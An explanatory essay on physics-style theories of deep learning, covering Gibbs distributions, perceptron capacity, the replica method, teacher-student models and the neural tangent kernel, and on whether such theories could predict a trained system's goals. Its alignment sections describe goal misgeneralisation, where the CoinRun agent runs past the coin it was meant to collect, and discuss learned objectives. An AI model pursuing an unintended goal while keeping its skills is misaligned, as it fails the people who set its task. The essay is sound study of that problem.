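# Physics-Style Theories of Deep Learning and What They Could Tell Us About Alignment

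## What is a physics-style theory of learning, and what does alignment ask of it?

Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a large adjustable function, and a computer adjusts it on examples until its outputs are good. Researchers still only partly understand why this works as well as it does. Since the 1980s, physicists and mathematicians have studied the problem with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its particles. They use a few averages to describe a network with billions of parts. AI alignment is a younger field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The two fields share the question of whether a theory of training could predict what a trained system will end up pursuing.

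### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be an image or a stretch of text, and θ is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the function does with x. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, compares the sum with a threshold and passes on a new signal. The weights and thresholds are the parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

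A network's hidden layers sit between its input and its output. For any given input, the signals in a hidden layer form a list of numbers, called the network's hidden representation of that input. These representations develop during training rather than being designed by anyone. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a textbook by two physicists, attributes the real power of deep networks to these learned representations, through which the network turns raw data, layer by layer, into forms that make the task easier.

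Training needs data, a loss and a rule for changing the parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the data. For a language model it is large when the network gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Training starts from random parameters. The computer then works out the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss climbs most steeply, and takes a small step the other way:

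θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the data, so its direction is a noisy estimate, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Agents that play games or control robots usually learn from rewards instead of correct answers, but the computer still adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the score.

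Engineers test a trained network on new examples from the same source as its training data. A low loss on these examples shows that the network has learned more than the examples it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence of how the network will behave when the inputs come from a different source or the world has changed. Most worries about alignment concern those situations.

### What a gas has to do with it

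A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow individually, but we can know the pressure without following them. Pressure is the average push of these molecules as they collide with the container wall, and with so many collisions the average barely fluctuates. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure and volume to temperature and the amount of gas, with no terms for individual molecules. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it also describes real, finite amounts of gas very well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) uses this point to argue for studying infinitely large networks.

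Physicists came to this strategy through steam engines, which existed before anyone could explain them. Thermodynamics codified how the engines behaved, and Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later derived its laws from the motion of particles. Roberts and Yaida take this history as their model and note that network theorists have one advantage over Boltzmann. Molecules were a disputed conjecture in his day, whereas engineers put the neurons into a network themselves and know exactly how each one works. Researchers can also record every weight and gradient during training. Networks are still hard to explain because they have so many parts, which interact in complicated ways.

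Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a dictionary for carrying ideas across. Its main entries are these:

| In a physical system | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| The state of each particle | The parameters |
| Energy | Loss |
| Temperature | Noise in the steps of SGD |
| The limit of infinitely many particles | The limit of a very large number of parameters |
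| A phase transition, such as freezing | The point where a network becomes just able to fit all its training data |

Pressure is missing from this list, but Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, found a candidate. Picture all the weights of a network as one arrow in a space of d dimensions. They studied networks whose output depends on the direction of the arrow and not on its length r, a property that standard components called normalisation layers give to large parts of real networks. In such a network the gradient always stands at right angles to the arrow, so every noisy step lengthens the arrow slightly. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, shortens it again. The length settles where the two effects balance:

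r² = T(d − 1)/λ

T is half the effective learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If we call λ the pressure p and r²/2 the volume V, the balance becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

The derivation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction the arrow can turn, but real gradient noise is generally uneven. The law is still surprising, because the particles of an ideal gas don't interact, while the weights of a network interact strongly. The framework also predicted, for real networks, how the spread of the weights changes with learning rate and weight decay. However, the law gives the length of the arrow, which does not directly affect the output in these networks.

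That example points to the main worry about the analogy. Shuffling the weights of a trained network destroys its abilities, whereas shuffling the molecules of a gas changes nothing. Training tunes the weights very finely, and a description by averages discards most of that tuning. Huang and Deng also caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and on how training proceeds, and that a network in training may never reach the kind of equilibrium that a gas in a box does.

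Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, uses a counting argument to explain why a simple theory of learning might exist. If any subset of N particles could interact in its own way, a theory would need about 2^N constants, as many as there are experiments to run, and would be no better than a table of results. Physical theories need far fewer constants because real interactions are sparse. When particles on a grid affect only their neighbours, the number of constants grows in proportion to N. Similar counting applies to learning. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort all the black-and-white images of nine pixels into two classes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a learner can succeed only because the sortings that people care about have structure. Roberts hopes that physicists' approach will help find that structure, but he grants that no principled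 theory has yet captured it.

Such theories produce typical-case predictions, which describe what happens on average or with high probability. Under statistical mechanics, for example, the air in a room could gather in one corner, but the probability is so small that no one plans for it. Simon and colleagues likewise prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees that cover every case.

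### From Hopfield to learning mechanics

The approach is older than modern deep learning. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield modeled memory by analogy with magnetic spins, the tiny magnets inside a material. His network could store patterns and recover a whole pattern from a fragment. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, traces the Boltzmann machine and the deep-belief network, both forerunners of today's systems, back to Hopfield's network. Later in the 1980s Elizabeth Gardner studied the capacity of networks. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts her work and Hopfield's model as milestones of the field.

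The physicist Giorgio Parisi and his colleagues also showed how to analyse energy landscapes over huge numbers of particles. Their work may explain why training a network seldom gets stuck. Ganguli explains that at a flat spot high up in a landscape with a billion dimensions, it is extremely unlikely that all billion directions lead upwards, so there is nearly always a way down. Huang and Deng warn, however, that nobody has verified the assumptions behind this argument for practical networks.

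A second wave began around 2016, when theorists worked out how very wide networks behave at their random starting point. By 2018 they could follow some of these networks through training. In 2024 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial ..." (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). In April 2026 Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that the scattered results were growing into one science, which they proposed to call learning mechanics.

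### What alignment asks

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, not unintended goals. A low training loss does not show that a system is aligned, because the system can score well for the wrong reason. Alignment depends on the learned objective, which is whatever the trained system steers towards across situations, including new ones.

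The standard example comes from a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but generally ran past the coin.

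This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies in a new level has a different, milder problem. Ngo and colleagues explain that the distinction matters because an agent that plans towards the wrong goal gets better at reaching it as its predictions of the world improve.

In CoinRun, "fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so a theory could predict the training curve perfectly without predicting which of the two the agent had learned. The two goals are easy to separate in practice. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent failed to get the coin much less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough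 for the agent to find coins anywhere. But both fixes required the experimenters to know which goals the agent might confuse.

### Two readings of "learned objective"

The claim that the agent's objective was to run right can mean two things. On the behavioural reading, it means that running right is the goal that best fits what the agent does. On the represented reading, it means that something inside the network stands for an outcome, and the network chooses actions by how likely they are to bring that outcome about. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and one can ascribe to it the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it does not search for anything. On their view, whether a system optimises depends on its internal structure,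 so behaviour alone cannot establish it.

Knowing a network's goal would be more useful on the represented reading. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) stresses that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, a person who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can pursue both at once, and will change plans on learning something new. If a network held a goal in this form, knowing the goal would give better grounds for predicting its actions in untested situations than a summary of its past behaviour would.

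CoinRun also shows that a quantity inside a system can look like a value even when the system's behaviour doesn't serve it. The training method used two components, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times. This mismatch has limited significance because the critic only guides training and does not choose moves during play. On Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the critic's high estimates at the wall would not count as the agent's objective, since that term covers only what the system actively uses to choose.

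Neither reading is easy to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering is as consistent with cheese-seeking as any other behavior. It is also unclear whether an ordinary mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. They conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, and they raise the same objection about vague boundaries to methods that examine a system's internals.

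Others are more hopeful about looking inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to walk to a target square on a grid. In one version the grid also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a small unintended goal or just navigated badly. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's hidden activity, and recovered a rough map of the model's and target's positions, along with plans several moves long. But the instructions had told the model where to go, so finding the target in its hidden activity doesn't show that probes can find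 an objective nobody assigned.

This matters because a mathematical theory needs a quantity to predict. In simple cases, the behavioural reading provides one, such as the share of test levels in which the agent misses the coin, which is an ordinary average. There is no agreed quantity yet for represented goals.

### Four questions of rising difficulty

One can therefore ask four things of a theory of training.

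1. How low will the loss go, given so much data and a network of such a size?
2. What do the hidden representations look like statistically? For example, how similar are the lists of numbers that two related inputs produce, and how does that similarity change in training?
3. Which algorithm does the network learn, meaning the procedure by which it gets from input to output?
4. Which objective does the system pursue, above all where the situation differs from training?

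The answers are ordered by how much each leaves open. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs right reach the same training score. They might even have similar representations, since a network could register the coin in its hidden layers and never act on it. However, a theory may not have to work through the answers in order. Langosco and colleagues plotted how often agents missed the coin against the share of training levels with randomly placed coins, and a theory might predict a curve like that without working out the algorithm. If a goal is something the network represents, though, the theory does seem to need the algorithm, because one has to know how the network uses a representation before calling it a goal.

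Some researchers nevertheless expect theory to help. Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for building learning mechanics. On safety, they argue that society will probably have to regulate powerful AI and will struggle to regulate what it cannot clearly describe. A theory that identified the variables that matter would give regulators something definite to work with. They also think theory could improve safety by helping mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained networks into components that people can understand. For instance, interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden activity, and a theory of training could show when that holds and why such components form.

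In the same paper, proponents of learning mechanics write that it will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. They assign the study of a model's goals to a "psychology" of networks, the level furthest from their physics. Most of their evidence concerns the loss, the course of training and the statistics of representations.

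## How does statistical mechanics predict what a typical network learns?

The oldest of these theories predicts how well a trained network will perform without modeling the training process. Elizabeth Gardner considered every possible setting of a network's weights, and worked out how many fit the training examples and what those settings have in common. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains that this turns learning into a familiar kind of physics problem. The examples act as "quenched disorder", which is randomness that stays fixed while the weights change, like impurities in a metal.

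### A probability for every setting of the weights

Suppose that training is noisy and goes on long enough for the network to lose all trace of its starting point. Statistical mechanics then gives each setting w of the weights the probability

P(w) = exp(−E(w)/T) / Z

Here E(w) is the training loss multiplied by the number of examples, and T is the temperature, which represents the strength of the noise. Z is the sum of exp(−E(w)/T) over all settings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution, and *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) uses it as a model of training. At a very high temperature, all settings are about equally likely. At temperature zero, only the settings with the lowest loss have nonzero probability, and if some settings fit the examples perfectly, Z is the number of such settings.

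Two settings with the same loss are equally likely, but some kinds of setting are far more numerous than others. Let R be an order parameter, and suppose that exp(N·S(R)) of the settings of N weights share the value R. S is the entropy per weight. If e(R) is the energy per weight of these settings, the chance of finding the network among them is proportional to exp(−N·f(R)/T), where

f(R) = e(R) − T·S(R)

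is the free energy. A group of settings can therefore win by fitting the data well or by being very large. The factor N makes the contest lopsided. In a network of 10,000 weights, a group whose f/T is lower by just 0.01 is more than 10⁴³ times as likely, so a calculation about probabilities ends up giving a nearly certain answer.

### How many random labels can one neuron memorise?

Gardner applied this to the perceptron, a single neuron with N inputs and N weights that outputs +1 or −1, according to the sign of its weighted sum. If P random inputs are each labelled by a coin flip, a perceptron with real-valued weights can fit almost any such set up to P = 2N, its capacity, and almost none beyond. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, points out that the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had already counted the labellings that a flat boundary can produce,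 which are exactly half of all labellings at P = 2N. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the capacity falls to about 0.833N. It cannot exceed N, because N such weights hold only N bits.

The binary perceptron also shows how an average over data sets can misrepresent the typical one. Each random example rules out half of all settings, so the average number that survive P examples is 2^(N−P), which stays above one until P reaches N. But when P is between 0.833N and N, almost no data set has a perfect fit. A few rare data sets with enormous numbers of fits keep the average above one. To describe the typical case, theorists instead average the logarithm of Z, which gives these rare data sets less weight.

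That average is hard to compute, and the replica method is a way round the difficulty. It starts from an identity:

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the network, all given the same examples. Averaging over the examples is then manageable and leaves a problem about how closely the copies resemble one another. Theorists solve this problem for whole numbers n, then let n go to zero, assuming the solution still holds there. They usually also assume that the copies are interchangeable, but this second assumption fails for random labels and binary weights. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, show that it gives a negative entropy beyond 0.833 examples per weight, which would mean fewer than one solution. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard took the capacity to be the point where the entropy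 reaches zero.

Mathematicians have largely confirmed these results, although the derivations above are not proofs. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the replica formulas for a broad class of single-layer models that learn a real rule. For random labels, *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that the binary capacity is at most 0.833, the value Krauth and Mézard had found. Ding and Sun had earlier proved that it is at least 0.833. Each of these two bounds assumes that an explicit function has its maximum at the location seen in numerical plots.

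### A student learns from a teacher

Random labels contain no rule to learn. To study learning, theorists let a second perceptron, the teacher, label the inputs with its own hidden weights w*. The student sees only the inputs and labels. The order parameter is the overlap between the two sets of weights:

R = (1/N) Σ wᵢw*ᵢ

Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. If the weight vectors of student and teacher stand at an angle θ, so do their boundaries, and the student is wrong exactly on the inputs that fall in the wedges between them. A random input lands there with probability θ/π. With weight vectors of standard length √N, R is the cosine of θ, so

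error = arccos(R)/π

An overlap of 0 gives an error of one half, the same as guessing, and an overlap of 1 gives no errors.

The calculation is short enough to do in full when the noise is very strong and the examples are numerous enough to make up for it. Let x be the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. As Kinzel explains, the error on the training examples then equals the error on new ones, and the free energy is

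f/T = x·arccos(R)/π − S(R)

For binary weights the entropy is S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1+R) ln(1+R) + (1−R) ln(1−R)]. The error term favours R = 1, and the entropy term favours R = 0, where most settings lie. For real-valued weights of fixed total length the entropy is ½ ln(1−R²), up to a constant, and minimising f gives an error of arctan(π/x)/π. The lowest point of the free energy gives these errors:

| x | Error, weights of +1 or −1 | Error, real-valued weights |
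|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

With real-valued weights, the error falls smoothly and approaches 1/x. Seung and colleagues found that smooth networks in general follow such an inverse power law. With binary weights, the free energy has two minima, one at a middling overlap and one at R = 1, where the student is an exact copy of the teacher. The two minima are equal at x = 1.69. Above that value, the exact copy has the lower free energy, and the error jumps from about 0.30 to zero. The poorer solution remains a local minimum until x = 2.08, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

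The noiseless case requires the replica method, and the result is similar. Lucibello and Malatesta place the jump at 1.245 examples per weight, while Barbier and colleagues give 1.249. Just below the jump, exponentially many students still fit every training example. A typical one has an overlap of about 0.69 with the teacher and misclassifies about 26% of new inputs. Just above the jump, only the teacher fits them all. Some researchers see a jump of this kind in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

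The jump marks the point where there are enough data to determine the answer, but an algorithm may need more to find it. Barbier and colleagues showed that approximate message passing, an efficient method that refines its guess about each weight in rounds, reaches the teacher only above 1.493 examples per weight, where the poor solution disappears. They tend to think that no efficient algorithm does better. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that can solve the problem, at least outside a window from 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight.

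### Hidden neurons that specialise

A network with hidden neurons can divide the work among them. Kinzel describes a committee machine, in which three binary perceptrons decide by majority vote, learning from a teacher that is a single perceptron. With few examples, all three members resemble the teacher equally. With more examples, one member suddenly matches the teacher exactly, and with still more, a second does too, which brings the error to zero. The third member ends up with no overlap with the teacher, because two votes are enough to decide every output and vastly more weight settings have no overlap with the teacher than match it.

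Physicists call this division of roles specialisation. It also explains why the error often falls during training, stalls for a long time and then falls again. During the stall, every student neuron resembles every teacher neuron equally. The error drops again once small initial differences have grown enough for the neurons to specialise. In large committee machines this drop can be discontinuous. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, found such a drop for both binary and continuous weights when the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights.

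A network can also fit its training data without learning anything from it. In a parity machine, the output is the product of the hidden neurons' signs. Kinzel reports that below a threshold number of examples, this kind of network can fit every example and still do no better than chance on new inputs, even when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights.

Theorists now study many of these cases together as multi-index models, in which the output depends on the input only through a few directions. Finding those directions is the hard part, and simple one-pass SGD can need a number of examples that grows as a high power of the input size d. But *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that, for almost all common models of this kind, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to recover the directions efficiently.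 *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) also describes the hard cases in the usual classification as brittle and arguably untypical, and proposes sensitivity to noise as a better guide to when efficient algorithms need far more data than is necessary in principle.

### Wide networks with as many examples as weights

Modern networks learn far more than a handful of directions. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose width grows in proportion to d. The number of weights and the number of training examples both grow in proportion to d². They note that large language models are in a roughly similar regime, since the most efficient training recipes increase parameters and data together.

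They found two phases, separated by a threshold in the number of training examples. Below the threshold, the ideal student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher, built from blends of the teacher's features, and none of its neurons matches a particular teacher neuron. Above it, student neurons begin to line up with individual teacher neurons, starting with those that affect the output most. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input specialise first. This specialisation lets a trained network beat a fixed-feature method, even one with about three times as many parameters. The theory describes only the trained state, and practical algorithms often failed to reach that state in experiments. For some teachers, particularly those whose output weights take only a few discrete values, the time to specialise appears to grow exponentially with d.

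Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, made the order of learning precise for one hidden layer. Let feature i have strength vᵢ in the teacher's output, with n examples, label noise Δ and remaining error ε. The data reveal the feature only if

(n/d)·vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold set by the neurons' nonlinearity. Each feature therefore arrives in its own jump, strongest first. The number of features above the threshold is the effective width, and students much wider than that overfitted when the researchers trained them with Adam, a standard variant of SGD. The derivation is heuristic. It agrees with simulations, but those began with the learnable features already in place, so they test what the data allow and not whether a search would succeed.

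Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied the training itself, with SGD using each example once. Before specialisation, a few order parameters are enough to predict the loss. They found no such short description for the period afterwards, but they could still estimate when specialisation starts. For a network of k hidden tanh neurons, the number of examples needed grows like k³/log k, while the number of weights grows only like k². Ordinary training in this model thus needs far more data than an ideal learner would.

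### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a related account, singular learning theory, that does not require a teacher of a special form. It describes a Bayesian learner, which holds a probability distribution over all weights and updates it on the data. With n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution w* is approximately F = n·L(w*) + λ ln n, where L is the loss and λ, the learning coefficient, depends on the geometry of the solutions nearby. The volume of weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, λ is d/2, and it is smaller where many changes to the weights do not affect the output. With little data, the learner therefore gives most probability to a rough solution with a small λ, and it may switch abruptly to a more accurate and intricate one as n grows. Researchers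 disagree about whether this applies to gradient descent, which follows a single path and does not visit weights in proportion to their probability. Supporters expect the same geometry to matter because noisy training should find larger regions more easily and leave them less easily. Sceptics answer that the theorem does not imply this. The binary perceptron is a clear example for them, because between about 1.25 and 1.49 examples per weight the Bayesian probability is concentrated on the teacher, but message passing fails to find it.

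### From the learning curve to the objective

The method predicts entire learning curves for the loss, including jumps. It also describes hidden representations through the overlaps between student and teacher neurons. It explains less about the algorithm the student learns, because the theorist chose the teacher, and saying that the student has copied the teacher is informative only when the two have the same form. A perceptron that labels inputs does not pursue an objective, but physicists have extended the teacher–student approach to learning from rewards.

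The assumptions about data limit where these answers apply. The basic theory treats inputs as independent random numbers, and Lucibello and Malatesta note that only their mean and variance affect the result. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended their theory to correlated inputs, and it also worked on images of handwritten digits. But the error formula still applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data. The student with an overlap of 0.69 is wrong on 26% of random inputs, but it would be wrong on every input from a source confined to the wedge between the two boundaries.

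Another problem in CoinRun was that the coin and the wall always appeared together. The perceptron equivalent is two inputs that are always equal in training. The examples then constrain only the sum of the two weights, however many there are, and entropy alone determines how that sum is divided. With real-valued weights the division is even on average, so a typical student would respond to both inputs. The CoinRun agents mostly ran past the coin, which suggests that their bias came from something this calculation leaves out, such as the architecture or the path training took.

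## Why can the neural tangent kernel limit not describe how a network acquires goals?

Gardner's approach leaves out the path that training takes from its random starting point. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed how to calculate that path for a network of any depth, in the limit where the number of neurons in each layer grows without bound. The equations of training become linear in this infinite-width limit, but the hidden layers barely change, so the theory cannot describe how a network with a random start acquires a goal that it represents internally. It can still describe how a network acquires a goal in the behavioural sense, and it may also describe how a network acquires goals during fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works.

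### How training on one input affects another

Suppose a network has a single output and takes one gradient step on one training example, an input x′ with the correct answer y′. If the loss is half the squared error, the step changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x′) lists how strongly the output at x′ depends on each parameter. The same step also changes the output at every other input x. For a small step away from the starting parameters θ₀, that output is almost linear in the parameters:

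f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Combining the two expressions gives

Δf(x) = −η K(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same parameters in the same way, so that training on one input also changes the output at the other. When K is zero, training on x′ does not change the output at x.

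This equation holds approximately for one small step in any network. Over many steps it usually stops being useful, because the gradients, and therefore the kernel, change with the parameters. Jacot and colleagues proved that this problem disappears as the layers widen, because the kernel approaches a limit that stays constant throughout training. Different random starting weights give the same limit, which depends only on the network's depth, the spread of its starting weights and its nonlinearity (the rule by which a neuron turns its summed input into a signal).

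### Fast and slow learning

With a constant kernel, one can solve for the whole of training. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples, and let K now stand for the table of kernel values between them. For small steps, and with a suitable unit of time,

de/dt = −K e

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. The error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others.

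Take two training inputs that the kernel hardly distinguishes. Each has a kernel value of 0.505 with itself, and they have 0.495 with each other. One eigenvector is the error that the two inputs have in common, with eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. The other is the difference between their errors, with eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. If the correct answers are 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0, training goes like this:

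| Time | Common error remaining | Difference remaining | Outputs (correct: 1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% | 0.32 and 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.52 and 0.47 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 1.00 and 0.00 |

By time 5, the network has learned the average answer but almost nothing about how to tell the inputs apart. The loss has dropped to 45% of its starting value and then seems to stall, although the slower part of the learning continues.

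Real data have a similar spread of eigenvalues. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, followed by 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a nearly constant function, so a wide network learns the overall average about forty times as fast as anything that tells the digits apart. They also trained networks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer towards a target along the second eigenvector. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely, while narrower ones reached the target sooner, probably because their kernels grew during training, which cannot happen in the limit.

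If training continues until the network fits every example, and its outputs started at zero, the final function is

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels yⱼ, and the weights depend only on the kernel. One can therefore calculate the trained network's output on a new input without examining any hidden neurons.

### Why the hidden layer stays random

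A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows where the constant kernel comes from. In the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i, and φ is the nonlinearity. At the start the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, and the factor 1/√n keeps the output at a moderate size. The same factor appears in the gradient, so each weight moves by only about 1/√n during training.

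With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01 and changes its neuron's contribution to the output by about 0.0001. Gradient descent makes all these changes in the direction that reduces the error, so they add up instead of cancelling and together change the output by about 1. The network can therefore learn its task while each neuron's signal changes by only about 1%. In the limit of infinite width, the similarity between the hidden representations of any two inputs stays exactly the same as at random initialisation.

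Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this effect does not require a wide network. Almost any smooth model behaves the same way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α to fit the data, and over that distance the model is nearly linear in its weights. They call this lazy training. Scaling a network's output by 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is its width, gives a different infinite-width limit, in which the neurons move and learn features.

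Chizat and colleagues also measured how much lazy training reduces accuracy. They trained widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. VGG-11 classified 89.7% of new images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after lazy training. For ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

Missing features account for only part of that gap. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly, because training hardly progressed along directions with very small eigenvalues. Another group's specially designed linearised network had reached 77.4%, and methods with fixed, unlearned features had reached 82% to 84%, but normal training beat them all. Chizat and colleagues concluded that networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

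### The argument about goals

To have a represented goal, a network needs an internal mechanism for choosing actions by their likely outcomes. Random weights will practically never contain one, so training has to build it. In the NTK limit, training does not change the hidden representations, so the network does not acquire a represented goal.

To represent a goal, a network must use information to judge outcomes, and the formula for the final function in the neural tangent kernel limit includes no such step. The network compares the new input with the training inputs and adds up their labels. If its random hidden layer is wide enough, the output weights can pick out the coin in a CoinRun level without a learned coin detector, but this doesn't make the coin a goal. Given enough examples of a planner's choices, the network could also imitate the planner in similar situations without evaluating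 where each action leads.

The other objection is that the hidden layers do change a little. Jacot and colleagues stress that these tiny changes matter collectively and let the lower layers contribute to learning, so it is too strong to claim that training stores nothing in the hidden layers. But the changes add up along the direction that the output weights project onto, and they are spread too thinly across the neurons to be useful for anything else.

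Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that pretraining does not help in the NTK limit: a pretrained network is no better than one with fresh random weights. In pretraining, a network first learns one task, usually from a great deal of data, and engineers then reuse it for another. They often keep the hidden layers fixed and train a new output layer. The result then depends only on how similar the hidden representations of different inputs are, and pretraining does not change those similarities in the NTK limit. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining also gives no benefit when engineers fine-tune the whole network.

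This also affects probes like those Arghal and colleagues used to recover a language model's plans. A linear probe is a new output layer on fixed features. In the NTK limit, training doesn't change those features, so a probe would find the same information in a trained network as in an untrained one and could not reveal a goal learned in training.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu compared the NTK limit with a feature-learning limit on two tasks where learned representations matter. The first used Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear around it. They tested these lists on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The second used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They first trained the network on many similar problems, using a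 method that looks for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new problem. Then they gave it one example of each of five characters and tested whether it could recognise new examples.

| Test | NTK limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Word analogies, trained on 100 million characters of Wikipedia | 0% | 43.3% |
| Word analogies, trained on a larger Wikipedia sample | 0% | 56.5% |
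| Recognising characters from one example (guessing gives 20%) | 47.8% | 66.4% |

The zeros follow from the theory, because in the kernel limit the lists of numbers for different words are still random and unrelated after training. The answer to an analogy is therefore a random pick from over 71,000 words. Real networks resembled the feature-learning limit much more closely. With 1,024 neurons in the hidden layer, they solved 42.6% and 55.7% of the analogies.

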